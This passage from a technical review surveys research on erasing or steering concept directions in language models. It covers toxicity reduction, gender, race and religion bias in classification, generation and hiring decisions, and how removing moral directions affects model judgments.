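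The 2026 paper also tested self-examination, which depends on the model recognizing its own harmful text. The model judges its continuation, tries again up to three times if it finds the text harmful, and refuses to answer if it also judges those attempts harmful. This worked about as well as GloSS. Toxicity was 0.243 with self-examination and 0.253 with GloSS in Qwen3 8B, and 0.276 and 0.228 in Gemma 2 9B. The comparison favors self-examination a little, because a refusal is never toxic. Still, these models could recognize enough of their own toxic text to avoid much of it when made to check. Running self-examination on a model already edited with GloSS would show whether the projection had weakened that ability.

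### Shrinking part of the final hidden state

*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* edits the final hidden state while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and used the masking procedure described earlier to find the toxic tokens in the continuations. For each toxic token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state, which is the direction that raises the token's probability fastest. They then found the main directions among these gradients.

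The mathematics shows what such directions represent. Token v gets the raw score w_v · h, where h is the final hidden state and w_v is the token's vector in the output matrix. If p_v is the probability of token v, the gradient for a toxic token y is

w_y − Σ p_v w_v

with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary. This is the toxic token's own output vector minus the average output vector, weighted by probability. The subspace therefore consists of directions that make particular toxic tokens more or less likely. A toxic prompt and a harmless one can differ in many other directions.

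The edit replaces h with h − βPh, where P projects onto the toxic subspace and β sets the strength. At β = 1 the edit would remove the subspace completely, but in Mistral 7B perplexity rose sharply once β reached about 0.7, so the researchers used weaker settings. The toxicity figures below are average Detoxify scores on a 100-point scale, for 20 tokens instead of ten, so they are not directly comparable with the GloSS results.

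| Model | β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.5 | 50.4 → 31.4 | 7.71 → 9.19 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.6 | 39.3 → 25.9 | 8.96 → 12.18 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.3 | 50.9 → 36.2 | 13.35 → 15.31 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.1 | 54.3 → 53.9 | 30.01 → 30.16 |

The edit had almost no effect on GPT-2 medium. The researchers suggest that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control, but GloSS more than halved the same model's toxicity by removing four directions. A simpler explanation is that the researchers kept 1,024 directions for every model, and GPT-2 medium's hidden states have only 1,024 dimensions. The "toxic subspace" was the entire space, so the edit multiplied every state by 0.9. That leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged and only makes the model's choices slightly more random.

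In Mistral 7B, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the space. Halving the components along them is a much broader edit than removing 45 directions, which is consistent with the larger rise in perplexity. Average accuracy on seven tests of reading, common sense and science still barely changed, from 69.6% to 70.0%.

Mistral 7B's continuations can still be insulting after the edit, even when their toxicity scores are low. One prompt ended "So, I'm starting to think she's full". The original model continued with "of" and an obscenity, and Detoxify scored the text 0.93. The edited model wrote "of it" and went on to complain about "experts", which lowered the score to 0.0006. The accusation is much the same in both versions, but the second uses a euphemism. Another prompt, about the broadcaster Glenn Beck, had the same result. In other examples the edit changed the subject completely instead of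 just replacing words, but average scores don't distinguish between these two effects.

In Mistral 7B, applying the edit selectively worked better than applying it constantly. A small classifier took the model's last hidden state as input and triggered a stronger edit only when it predicted a toxic next token. Toxicity was 28.6, compared with 31.4 for the constant edit, and perplexity was 8.58 instead of 9.19. The last hidden state must therefore contain information about upcoming toxicity before the edit is applied.

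### Why lower toxicity does not refute the warning about erasure

Singh and colleagues warned that a model might write more toxic text if it could no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text. The projection results mostly don't test this, because they mostly concern how a model produces toxic text rather than how it recognizes it. A model can use one direction to represent that a prompt is toxic and another to raise the probability of an insult. Removing the second direction reduces insults and leaves the first intact.

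In the invented model from the previous section, the log-odds of writing an insult are −3 + (a − b)z, where z is the toxicity of the prompt, a is the strength of imitation and b is the strength of avoidance. Erasing the toxicity label fixes z at 0.5. A projection on the output side leaves z unchanged but removes the term (a − b)z, assuming that the −3 comes from elsewhere in the model. The table shows the probability of an insult after a toxic prompt.

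| Edit | Imitation only (a = 2, b = 0) | Stronger avoidance (a = 2, b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.7% |
| Label erased | 12% | 1.8% |
| Output direction removed | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Both edits make the imitating model less toxic and the avoiding model more toxic. An output-side projection removes any push toward or away from insults.

That second effect would be easy to miss in the published experiments. Almost all the models were base models, which tend to continue abuse with more abuse, and the one exception, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B, was already quite toxic. The main tests used prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, where the push toward obscene words is strongest. On harmless prompts, or in a chat model that suppresses obscene words, the same projection could help less or even do some harm.

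The distinction between directions for writing toxic text and directions for recognizing it is also a simplification. In GPT-2 medium, the tokens closest to Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe were obscenities, so the two kinds of direction probably overlap, and removing one could damage the other.

How far such damage could spread depends on where the edit is made. For any given text, editing the last hidden state leaves the computation in earlier layers unchanged, so probes on those layers would detect toxicity just as accurately. The model's answer to a question such as "Is this comment toxic?" could still change, because it depends on the edited state.

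GloSS begins editing at an earlier layer, so later layers receive altered states. But it changes only the feed-forward weights, so attention heads and unedited early layers can still add components along the removed directions. The hidden states are therefore not guaranteed to lose those components, let alone satisfy linear guardedness.

None of this evidence directly tests whether an edited model can still recognize toxicity. Wang and colleagues used only the classifier they had trained before the edit. The main experiments in the two GloSS papers measured toxicity, perplexity and the quality of the generated text. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* added general benchmarks, none of which contain questions about toxicity. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could show the original and edited models the same labeled comments, compare their answers, and train new probes at each layer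 of both.

### How steering compares

Steering also lowers toxicity, and it doesn't need a list of bad words. Singh and colleagues tested mean matching and MiMiC on GPT-2 large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts, a setup quite different from the projection experiments. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API and measured their perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
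|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| MiMiC | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

MiMiC reduced expected maximum toxicity by about a quarter. It also made the text slightly less varied, with distinct words falling from 58 to 54 per 100 tokens. DExperts, an older method, did better on both toxicity and perplexity, but it requires training separate models to adjust token probabilities. Singh and colleagues suggest that one reason steering fell short is that they fitted the edit to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied it at every step of generation, when the sentence is usually unfinished.

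Simai and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B with their conditional autoencoder. Replacing the whole hidden state at every step can let reconstruction errors build up. They therefore decoded each state twice, once with the label "toxic" and once with the label "non-toxic", and added only the difference to the original state:

h′ = h + β[d(z, non-toxic) − d(z, toxic)]

Here z is the compressed state, d is the decoder and β is the strength of the edit. Much of the reconstruction error is the same in both decodings and cancels out. The edit applies to every state, toxic or not, so it needs no trigger.

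Stronger steering makes text less toxic but also less relevant to the prompt, so the researchers compared methods at settings with about equal topicality, the similarity in meaning between a prompt and its continuation. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of 20 tokens per prompt and the unedited model to compute perplexity.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
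| Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 |
| MiMiC, weak | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Autoencoder, weak | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| MiMiC, strong | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Autoencoder, strong | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At the weak setting, the autoencoder cut toxicity by 55% and raised perplexity by 11%. It beat MiMiC by only 0.004 in toxicity and by a modest margin in perplexity. At the strong setting, both methods nearly eliminated measured toxicity but roughly doubled perplexity.

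The methods score similarly on topicality, but the unedited model's continuations stay closer to the prompt. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from changing the subject, especially since topic and toxicity are hard to separate in these prompts. The perplexity scores come from the unedited model, which assigns more probability to abuse after an abusive prompt, so a polite continuation would probably score worse even if it were perfectly fluent.

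No experiment here compares GloSS or the gradient-based edit with MiMiC or the autoencoder on the same model and prompts, so the percentages don't show which methods work better. GloSS removes the chosen component from all feed-forward output, whatever the prompt, while Singh and colleagues left a state alone if it was already closer to the harmless average. Their rule should protect harmless text better if it classifies states correctly.

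### Refusal and other ways of avoiding toxic text

A chat model can avoid toxic text by refusing, changing the subject or answering politely, and a projection could affect one of these without the others. Suppose that ablating a direction stopped a chat model from refusing abusive requests, but the model still did not write abuse. The direction may have represented refusal and had little to do with toxicity. Or it may have carried part of the toxicity signal, while other directions carried enough of the rest to keep the model polite. The model may also have been unlikely to write toxic text anyway, since fine-tuning can lower the probability of obscene words without any refusal. Running new toxicity probes on the ablated model and trying the same ablation on its base version would help to tell these explanations apart.

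## Does erasing gender, race or religion make a model's behaviour less biased?

Gender should not affect how a program sorts biographies by profession. The goal of erasing gender, race or religion is therefore to stop the model from distinguishing between groups. Erasing toxicity, by contrast, risks leaving the model unable to distinguish toxic text from non-toxic text.

Erasure should be better suited to reducing bias, and it has done so in most published tests, though by very different amounts. One difficulty is that linear guardedness is guaranteed only across a whole dataset, while complaints of unfairness usually compare people in the same position, such as male and female surgeons.

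### Sorting biographies by profession

The usual test uses the Bias in Bios biographies, which cover 28 professions. A classifier's true-positive rate for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons it labels as surgeons. If it finds 90% of the male surgeons and 75% of the female ones, the true-positive-rate gap for that profession is 0.15. To get a single number, researchers square the gaps for all professions, average them and take the square root. Squaring stops a gap that favours women in one profession from cancelling a gap that favours men in another.

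Singh and colleagues edited the final hidden states of three models, then trained a linear classifier to predict professions from the edited states. They compared LEACE with two steering methods, mean matching and MiMiC, which moved the states for men's biographies toward those for women's. MiMiC matches covariances as well as averages. The table shows the gap, with profession accuracy in brackets.

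| Model | No edit | LEACE | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.133 (79.5%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

LEACE barely reduced accuracy, but it substantially reduced the gap only in GPT-2. In BERT and Llama 2 it removed 12% and 7% of the gap, while MiMiC removed about 40%. This is probably because gender differences within professions can remain after LEACE, and MiMiC removes some of them by matching the covariances.

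Erasing gender reduces bias less if the profession classifier is retrained afterwards, because the new classifier can learn to use substitutes for gender. In the first tests of LEACE on BERT, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier, but only to 0.158 with a retrained one.

INLP narrowed the gap more than LEACE did, but it also lowered accuracy more. With BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470.

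The gap between women and men can shrink even when results get worse for both. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) found that INLP narrowed the gap from 15.7 to 12.1 percentage points, but the true-positive rate fell from 80.6% to 78.9% for women and from 78.7% to 76.8% for men. The gap widened in 14% of professions. If a hospital used such a classifier to decide who sees an advertisement for surgeons, some female surgeons could miss it because of an edit meant to help them.

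### Gender within a profession

Erasing gender across all professions at once can make it readable within each of them. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on erasure for tasks with two classes and attributes with two groups. If one group is more common in one class, no edit can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each class without also destroying the linear signal for the task. They call the attribute information that remains within a class "conditional leakage".

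A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a dataset has 100 men, of whom 80 are surgeons and 20 are nurses, and 100 women, of whom 20 are surgeons and 80 are nurses. Each hidden state has two numbers:

- The first is p + n, where p is +1 for a surgeon and −1 for a nurse. The noise n follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- The second is g, which is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman.

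The covariance with gender is 0.6 for the first number and 1 for the second. The second number gives gender exactly, so LEACE measures gender as g. It subtracts 0.6g from the first number and g from the second, which leaves (p + n − 0.6g, 0). The first number now has these averages:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nurses | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

After the edit, men and women have the same overall average, so linear guardedness holds. But among surgeons, the average is 1.2 higher for women, and a randomly chosen female surgeon scores above a randomly chosen male surgeon 80% of the time. Before the edit, the first number contained no information about gender beyond what the profession implied. LEACE added gender information to offset the fact that most of the men are surgeons.

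This also affects decisions. The next table shows the results of training a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to predict profession from a large sample of such states.

| Edit | Male surgeons found | Female surgeons found | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| LEACE | 66% | 95% | 71% |
| Erasure within each profession | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Without an edit, the classifier uses gender as a clue and misses many female surgeons. After LEACE, it misses many male surgeons instead, and the gap is nearly as large but favours women. The root mean square of the gaps doesn't show their direction, so some of the bias that remained in Singh and colleagues' results could be reversed in the same way.

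The last row uses task-conditional LEACE, an alternative proposed by He and colleagues. It removes the covariance between state and gender within each profession, but leaves gender predictable from profession. Here, the method treats male and female surgeons equally. Fitting it requires a profession label and a gender label for each text, and enough examples of every combination.

The proof uses the fact that the total covariance between a state and gender is the average covariance within professions plus a part that comes from differences between professions. LEACE makes this total zero. If surgeons and nurses still have different average states, and one profession has a higher share of men, then the between-profession part is not zero, so the within-profession part must be equal and opposite. In the example, the within-profession part for the state's first number is −0.384 and the between-profession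 part is +0.384.

The same conflict applies to nonlinear erasers. He and colleagues proved that if edited states are completely independent of gender overall but still contain information about profession, they must depend on gender within at least one profession.

They tested the theory on images. In one experiment, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment that often occurs together with a collapsed lung. The results below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

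| | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| The same, better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Before LEACE, the linear classifier detected collapsed lungs better in patients who had a tube than in those who did not, as in the invented example. LEACE reversed this difference. Task-conditional LEACE restored most of the diagnostic accuracy but did not make the tubes harder to detect, partly because its guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers.

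The usual check, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE, would have missed the leak because it scored exactly 0.5 for tubes. For biographies, it would be better to test probes within each profession, especially those dominated by one gender. The extra performance lost with LEACE depends on how strongly the task and the attribute are associated. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs, most of the loss for linear classifiers occurred in the most strongly associated pairs.

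### Bias by neighbours

Gender can also survive in the distances between representations. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of word vectors that other researchers had debiased. The first set had a gender direction removed from words that should be neutral. The second had been trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original vectors and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words in the first set and 85.6% in the second. Without debiasing, the match was almost perfect. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier could therefore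 learn to prefer one stereotyped group of words without using any explicitly gendered word.

They measured this by counting how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female, and called the measure bias by neighbours. Among professions in the first set, its correlation with a word's original bias was 0.747 before debiasing and 0.606 after.

Neither of those methods guarantees linear guardedness. INLP did break up the two large clusters in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on GloVe vectors, where the overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.3%. But the correlation between professions' original bias and their neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Part of the remaining correlation may be harmless. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" would still count as male by this measure if it were close to other scientific words that had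 originally leaned male, even if they were close only because their meanings are similar.

Singh and colleagues also defined an average version of the measure, the difference between two mean squared distances: one between texts of the same gender and one between texts of different genders. If men's states have total variance V₁, women's have V₂, and the averages are a distance m apart, then

- the mean squared distance between two men is 2V₁, and
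- the mean squared distance between a man and a woman is V₁ + V₂ + m².

LEACE makes m zero, but V₁ and V₂ can still differ. MiMiC makes them equal too, so the two mean distances are the same.

Equal mean distances don't rule out local clusters. In the earlier example of insults and irony, toxic states lie at two opposite corners of a square and harmless states at the other two. The mean squared distance is 4 both within and between the classes, but every state's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. Measuring neighbours directly is therefore more informative than the proof. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the share expected by chance in that dataset. Mean matching alone was less effective.

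### Generated text about gender and religion

Bias in generated text is harder to remove, because the model needs most of the context to write sensibly. After "The man performing surgery is a", the word "doctor" should remain likely because of "surgery", whatever the person's gender. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, adapted INLP to this setting. Their method, autoregressive INLP or A-INLP, projects GPT-2's representation of the preceding text each time the model chooses a token. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with the original ones:

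p(w) = α · p_projected(w) + (1 − α) · p_original(w)

At α = 1 this is plain INLP, and at α = 0 it is the unedited model. Researchers can fix α in advance or recompute it at every step. Recomputing it starts with the likely next tokens that are sensitive to bias, meaning that their word vectors lie far along a gender or religion direction. α is the average distance of these tokens along that direction, with more probable tokens given more weight, so the edit is strongest where a stereotype is most likely to appear.

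Liang and colleagues measured gender bias with a classifier of "regard", or how favourably a sentence portrays someone. On prompts about how much respect a person receives, the difference between men and women in negative continuations fell from 0.160 to 0.003. On prompts about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, but the difference in positive continuations rose slightly, from 0.004 to 0.012.

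For religion, Liang and colleagues used StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped completion to one that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50 means no preference. StereoSet also scores language ability by how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. They tested two projections, which they had trained for different lengths of time.

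| Method | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.0 | 88.5 |
| INLP, first projection | 55.9 | 82.8 |
| A-INLP, first projection | 54.6 | 89.1 |
| INLP, second projection | 50.2 | 86.6 |
| A-INLP, second projection | 50.0 | 88.6 |

Mixing in the original probabilities avoided the loss of language ability in this test. The trade-off between fairness and language ability was stronger in the wider tests, where full projection produced the fairest text but the worst predictions. Human raters noticed only small changes in text about religion. On a scale from 1 to 5, average fairness rose from 3.93 to 4.00 and clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The gap in fairness between prompts that named different religions changed more, falling from 0.74 to 0.59.

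Results on short templates probably overstate how well the method works on ordinary text. The best gender classifier for building the projection was about 88% accurate on templates but only 64% accurate on sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A projection removes only what its classifier can detect, and Liang and colleagues found bias much harder to reduce in natural contexts.

### Hiring and admissions

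Decisions about applicants allow a cleaner test because researchers can change only the name on an application. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked small chat models to make yes-or-no decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested a race. Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian applicants. Instructions not to discriminate often increased the bias or made the model reject everyone.

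They then looked for a subspace of the hidden state that represented race, such that swapping its contents between two applicants would change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. In Gemma, a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048 worked best. They either projected this subspace out or replaced its contents with the average over applicants. Their bias score ranges from 0, when equally qualified applicants get the same decision whatever their race, to a maximum of 50.

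| Edit to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias | Admissions: change in acceptance rate | Hiring: bias | Hiring: change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Race subspace averaged | 5.75 | +5 points | 5.31 | +2 points |
| Race subspace projected out | 2.60 | +8 points | 0 | −64 points |
| Random subspace projected out | 0 | −55 points | 0 | −64 points |

The bias scores of zero are failures, because the model rejected every applicant. Bias scores should be reported with an acceptance rate, just as toxicity scores should be reported with a measure of fluency. Projection also sets part of the model's state to zero, which may be rare in normal use, while averaging keeps that part in its usual range.

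Nguyen and Tan had less success when they changed the prompt. A subspace fitted to admissions still reduced bias in hiring, from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented the applicants' details as a bulleted list, averaging the subspace lowered the acceptance rate by 37 points.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports much more consistent results with larger models and real résumés. Four open models of 12 to 27 billion parameters showed less than 2 points of racial bias when given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt brought the bias back. In Mistral Small 24B, the difference in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Wherever such bias appeared in these tests, it favoured Black over White candidates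 and women over men.

Their edit uses one direction for race and one for gender at every layer, which they fitted on a separate set of synthetic decisions. For each direction u, it changes the hidden state x of every token to

x − (u · x − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. All candidates then have the same position along u, and it is one that the model is used to. The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit doesn't depend on which group a model favours, whereas adding a fixed vector toward one group would reduce bias in some models and increase it in others.

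Erasure lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit also worked when race was only implied. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse or at Georgetown or Emory. Even without names, the models favoured the candidates from historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of that preference, although it had been fitted using names. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but the result suggests that the direction represents race more generally.

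The edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. To get u, Karvonen and Marks divided each coordinate of the difference between the group averages by that coordinate's standard deviation, so removing u doesn't generally make the averages equal. They say the edited models may still represent race and gender. The models' decisions still became nearly independent of both. LEACE, which does guarantee guardedness on the data used to fit it, left most of the gap in BERT and Llama 2.

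Differences between the tests may explain much of this. When researchers change only the name on a résumé, race and gender are independent of qualifications, so the conflict He and colleagues describe doesn't arise. In real biographies, men and women differ in profession and in what they write about themselves. Real job applicants probably differ in similar ways, so the edit could leave more bias in actual hiring than it did in these experiments.

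## What changes when moral directions are removed?

Almost everyone wants language models to tell right from wrong, so researchers remove moral directions mainly to find out which judgments depend on them. Most of the evidence concerns how models rate or continue text, with only a little on which actions they choose.

### Finding a moral direction

Researchers usually compute a moral direction the same way as in mean projection. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones through several open models. One good deed was smuggling clean water into a war-torn city, and one bad deed was setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. At each layer, they subtracted the average last-token hidden state of the bad sentences from that of the good ones and scaled the result to length 1. A new sentence's moral score is the component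 of its hidden state along this direction.

Because the sentences are so extreme, the direction could represent drama or disaster instead of morality. To check, the researchers used the direction to score 464 other scenarios that people had rated for earlier studies, and the scores correlated significantly with the human ratings. The scores did not correlate with human ratings of how large animals are, how warm US states are or how wet different kinds of weather are. None of these controls involves anything good or bad, so they can't show whether the direction represents moral value or just pleasantness.

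### Bad deeds and bad grammar

Cho and colleagues tested whether models represent different kinds of "good" separately. They wrote sentences about 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, in four versions each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life". Human ratings of morality and grammar for these 68 sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

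A second set of 68 sentences paired the same actions with background objects at four price levels. In one example, the kidney donor notices a cheap Casio or a Patek Philippe on the nurse's wrist, and the model has to rate the value of the watch.

Grammatical errors hardly affected the models' moral ratings, which agreed closely with human ones. But morality did affect many models' grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 for grammar to the correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects, even though that sentence contained the error "retirement saving". The table shows how each model's ratings correlated with the property it was supposed to rate and with morality.

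| Model | Grammar ratings: grammar | Grammar ratings: morality | Price ratings: price | Price ratings: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

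OLMo 3.1's price ratings depended almost entirely on whether the sentence described a good deed. Claude Opus 4.6 made neither mistake, and Cho and colleagues did not find the problem in the large closed models they tested.

The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40 on sentences chosen to be equally predictable at every level of grammar. So the overlap isn't explained on its own by models giving lower ratings to unusual sentences, including immoral and ungrammatical ones. The overlap also appeared in the hidden states of base models, so training a model to be a harmless assistant isn't the cause.

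### Why flipping a direction is not erasing it

Cho and colleagues then edited the moral direction at one layer at a time. They replaced each hidden state x with

x − αd(d·x)

where d is the moral direction. Setting α to 1 gives directional ablation, which removes the component along d. They tried this first, but it gave no reliable effect even on moral ratings. They therefore set α to 2 for the main experiments, which reverses the component. A state with a component of 3 along the moral direction ends up with −3.

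This flip lowered correlations with human moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. It raised the correlation between price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also improved after edits to middle layers, though the effect varied between layers. Two other models gave similar results, and ratings of animal size and the other unrelated properties did not change consistently.

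Flipping a direction removes no information, because a second flip restores the original state. The results therefore show that the direction influences the ratings, but not how a model behaves without moral information.

The moral ratings suggest that the model had other sources of information about moral value. If it had relied on this direction alone, flipping it should have reversed the ratings and produced a strong negative correlation. The correlation was 0.68, so the ratings were still mostly in the right order. The model may also represent moral value along other directions, or later layers may recompute it from the words. Either would help explain why a single removal had so little effect. Sampling error may also have contributed, since the direction came from only 96 sentences.

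The improvement in price ratings could also come from cancellation. Suppose a model's price rating is p + 0.6m, where p is the object's real value and m is the morality of the action, and half of the 0.6m comes through the direction d and half from elsewhere. Removing d leaves p + 0.3m, which is still biased. Flipping d turns its half into −0.3m, which cancels the other half and leaves p. The ratings would then look repaired even though moral information still affected them through both routes.

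### Removing one moral foundation at a time

A model could represent betrayal differently from cruelty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, tested this with the six categories of moral foundations theory from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each category is paired with its violation, such as care with harm or fairness with cheating.

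Each foundation's direction comes from a probe trained to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones. The loyalty direction, for example, therefore separates text about loyalty or betrayal from text about neither, whereas Cho and colleagues' direction in *Value Entanglement* separates good deeds from bad ones.

In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between six directions for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore seem to share something, which may be morality or the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to have. The study didn't test emotional charge separately.

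The ablation experiment used the larger OLMo-2 7B. Reblitz-Richardson projected one foundation's direction out of the hidden states at a chosen layer and measured how this changed the model's continuations of 48 prompts. Removing a direction harmed continuations about its own foundation more than those about the others. The difference was 0.12 on the study's scale at layer 4 and grew to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction moved the text toward its foundation, and higher strengths moved it further, but the largest effects came from additions that pushed the hidden states far outside their normal range.

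Reblitz-Richardson calls these results preliminary because the experiment had no control that removed a random direction. Text about care probably also has a larger component along the care direction than other text does, so the extra harm could come from a larger edit.

Even if the effect is real, it concerns what the model writes about. A model that gets worse at continuing a story about betrayal may not have become more likely to betray anyone.

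Removing all six directions would still leave much of the model's information about moral conflict. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, only about 11% of the squared length of a dilemma direction lay in the space spanned by the six foundation directions. Some of the remainder probably reflects writing style, since the dilemmas read like stories and the sentences used for single foundations don't. But some may represent the conflict itself, and an eraser fitted to single foundations would leave most of it in place.

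### Moral content, judgment and the word "morally"

Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", and an edit to the model changes that answer. The edit may have affected the model's representation of moral content, its ability to judge conduct by any standard, or just its response to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini designed their study of 14 models (1 to 14 billion parameters) to distinguish between these possibilities.

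The researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases, each with a better and a worse version, and had five people check which standard each pair involved. The 80 moral pairs included comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. The last 40 described things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Every pair appeared with and without "morally" at the end. The researchers scored a model's verdict on each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. The better version's score minus the worse version's measures the strength of the model's preference for the better one.

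Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, to find features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. These features responded largely to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on neutral phrases ending in that word, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the word, they were mostly close to inactive, even on moral phrases. An eraser fitted to moral prompts ending in "morally" and neutral prompts ending in something else could therefore erase mainly information about that word.

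#### The stance direction

The models seem to represent approval and disapproval in much the same way whatever the standard. Liga and colleagues computed a "stance direction" by taking the average hidden state for the better versions of non-moral pairs and subtracting the average for the worse versions. Adding this direction three quarters of the way through the network made verdicts more favourable for every kind of pair, in all 14 models. Verdicts shifted by 40% to 240% of the usual difference between a pair's two versions.

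They also computed one such direction from moral pairs alone and another from non-moral pairs alone. The cosine between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across models. Projecting out one direction removes a share of the other's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, here 52% to 88%. Erasing the difference between right and wrong would therefore also remove much of the difference between polite and rude, or between careful and reckless.

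This fits the results in *Value Entanglement*. Cho and colleagues' moral direction is a good-minus-bad direction, so it probably contains a large share of general approval. That could be why changing it affected ratings of grammar and price. But Liga and colleagues added the stance direction rather than removing it, so it is less certain how much a model depends on it.

#### The category direction

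Models also represent which standard applies. Liga and colleagues had models complete phrases followed by "is a matter of", with five standards to choose from. For 81 to 92% of prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard that the human annotators had chosen.

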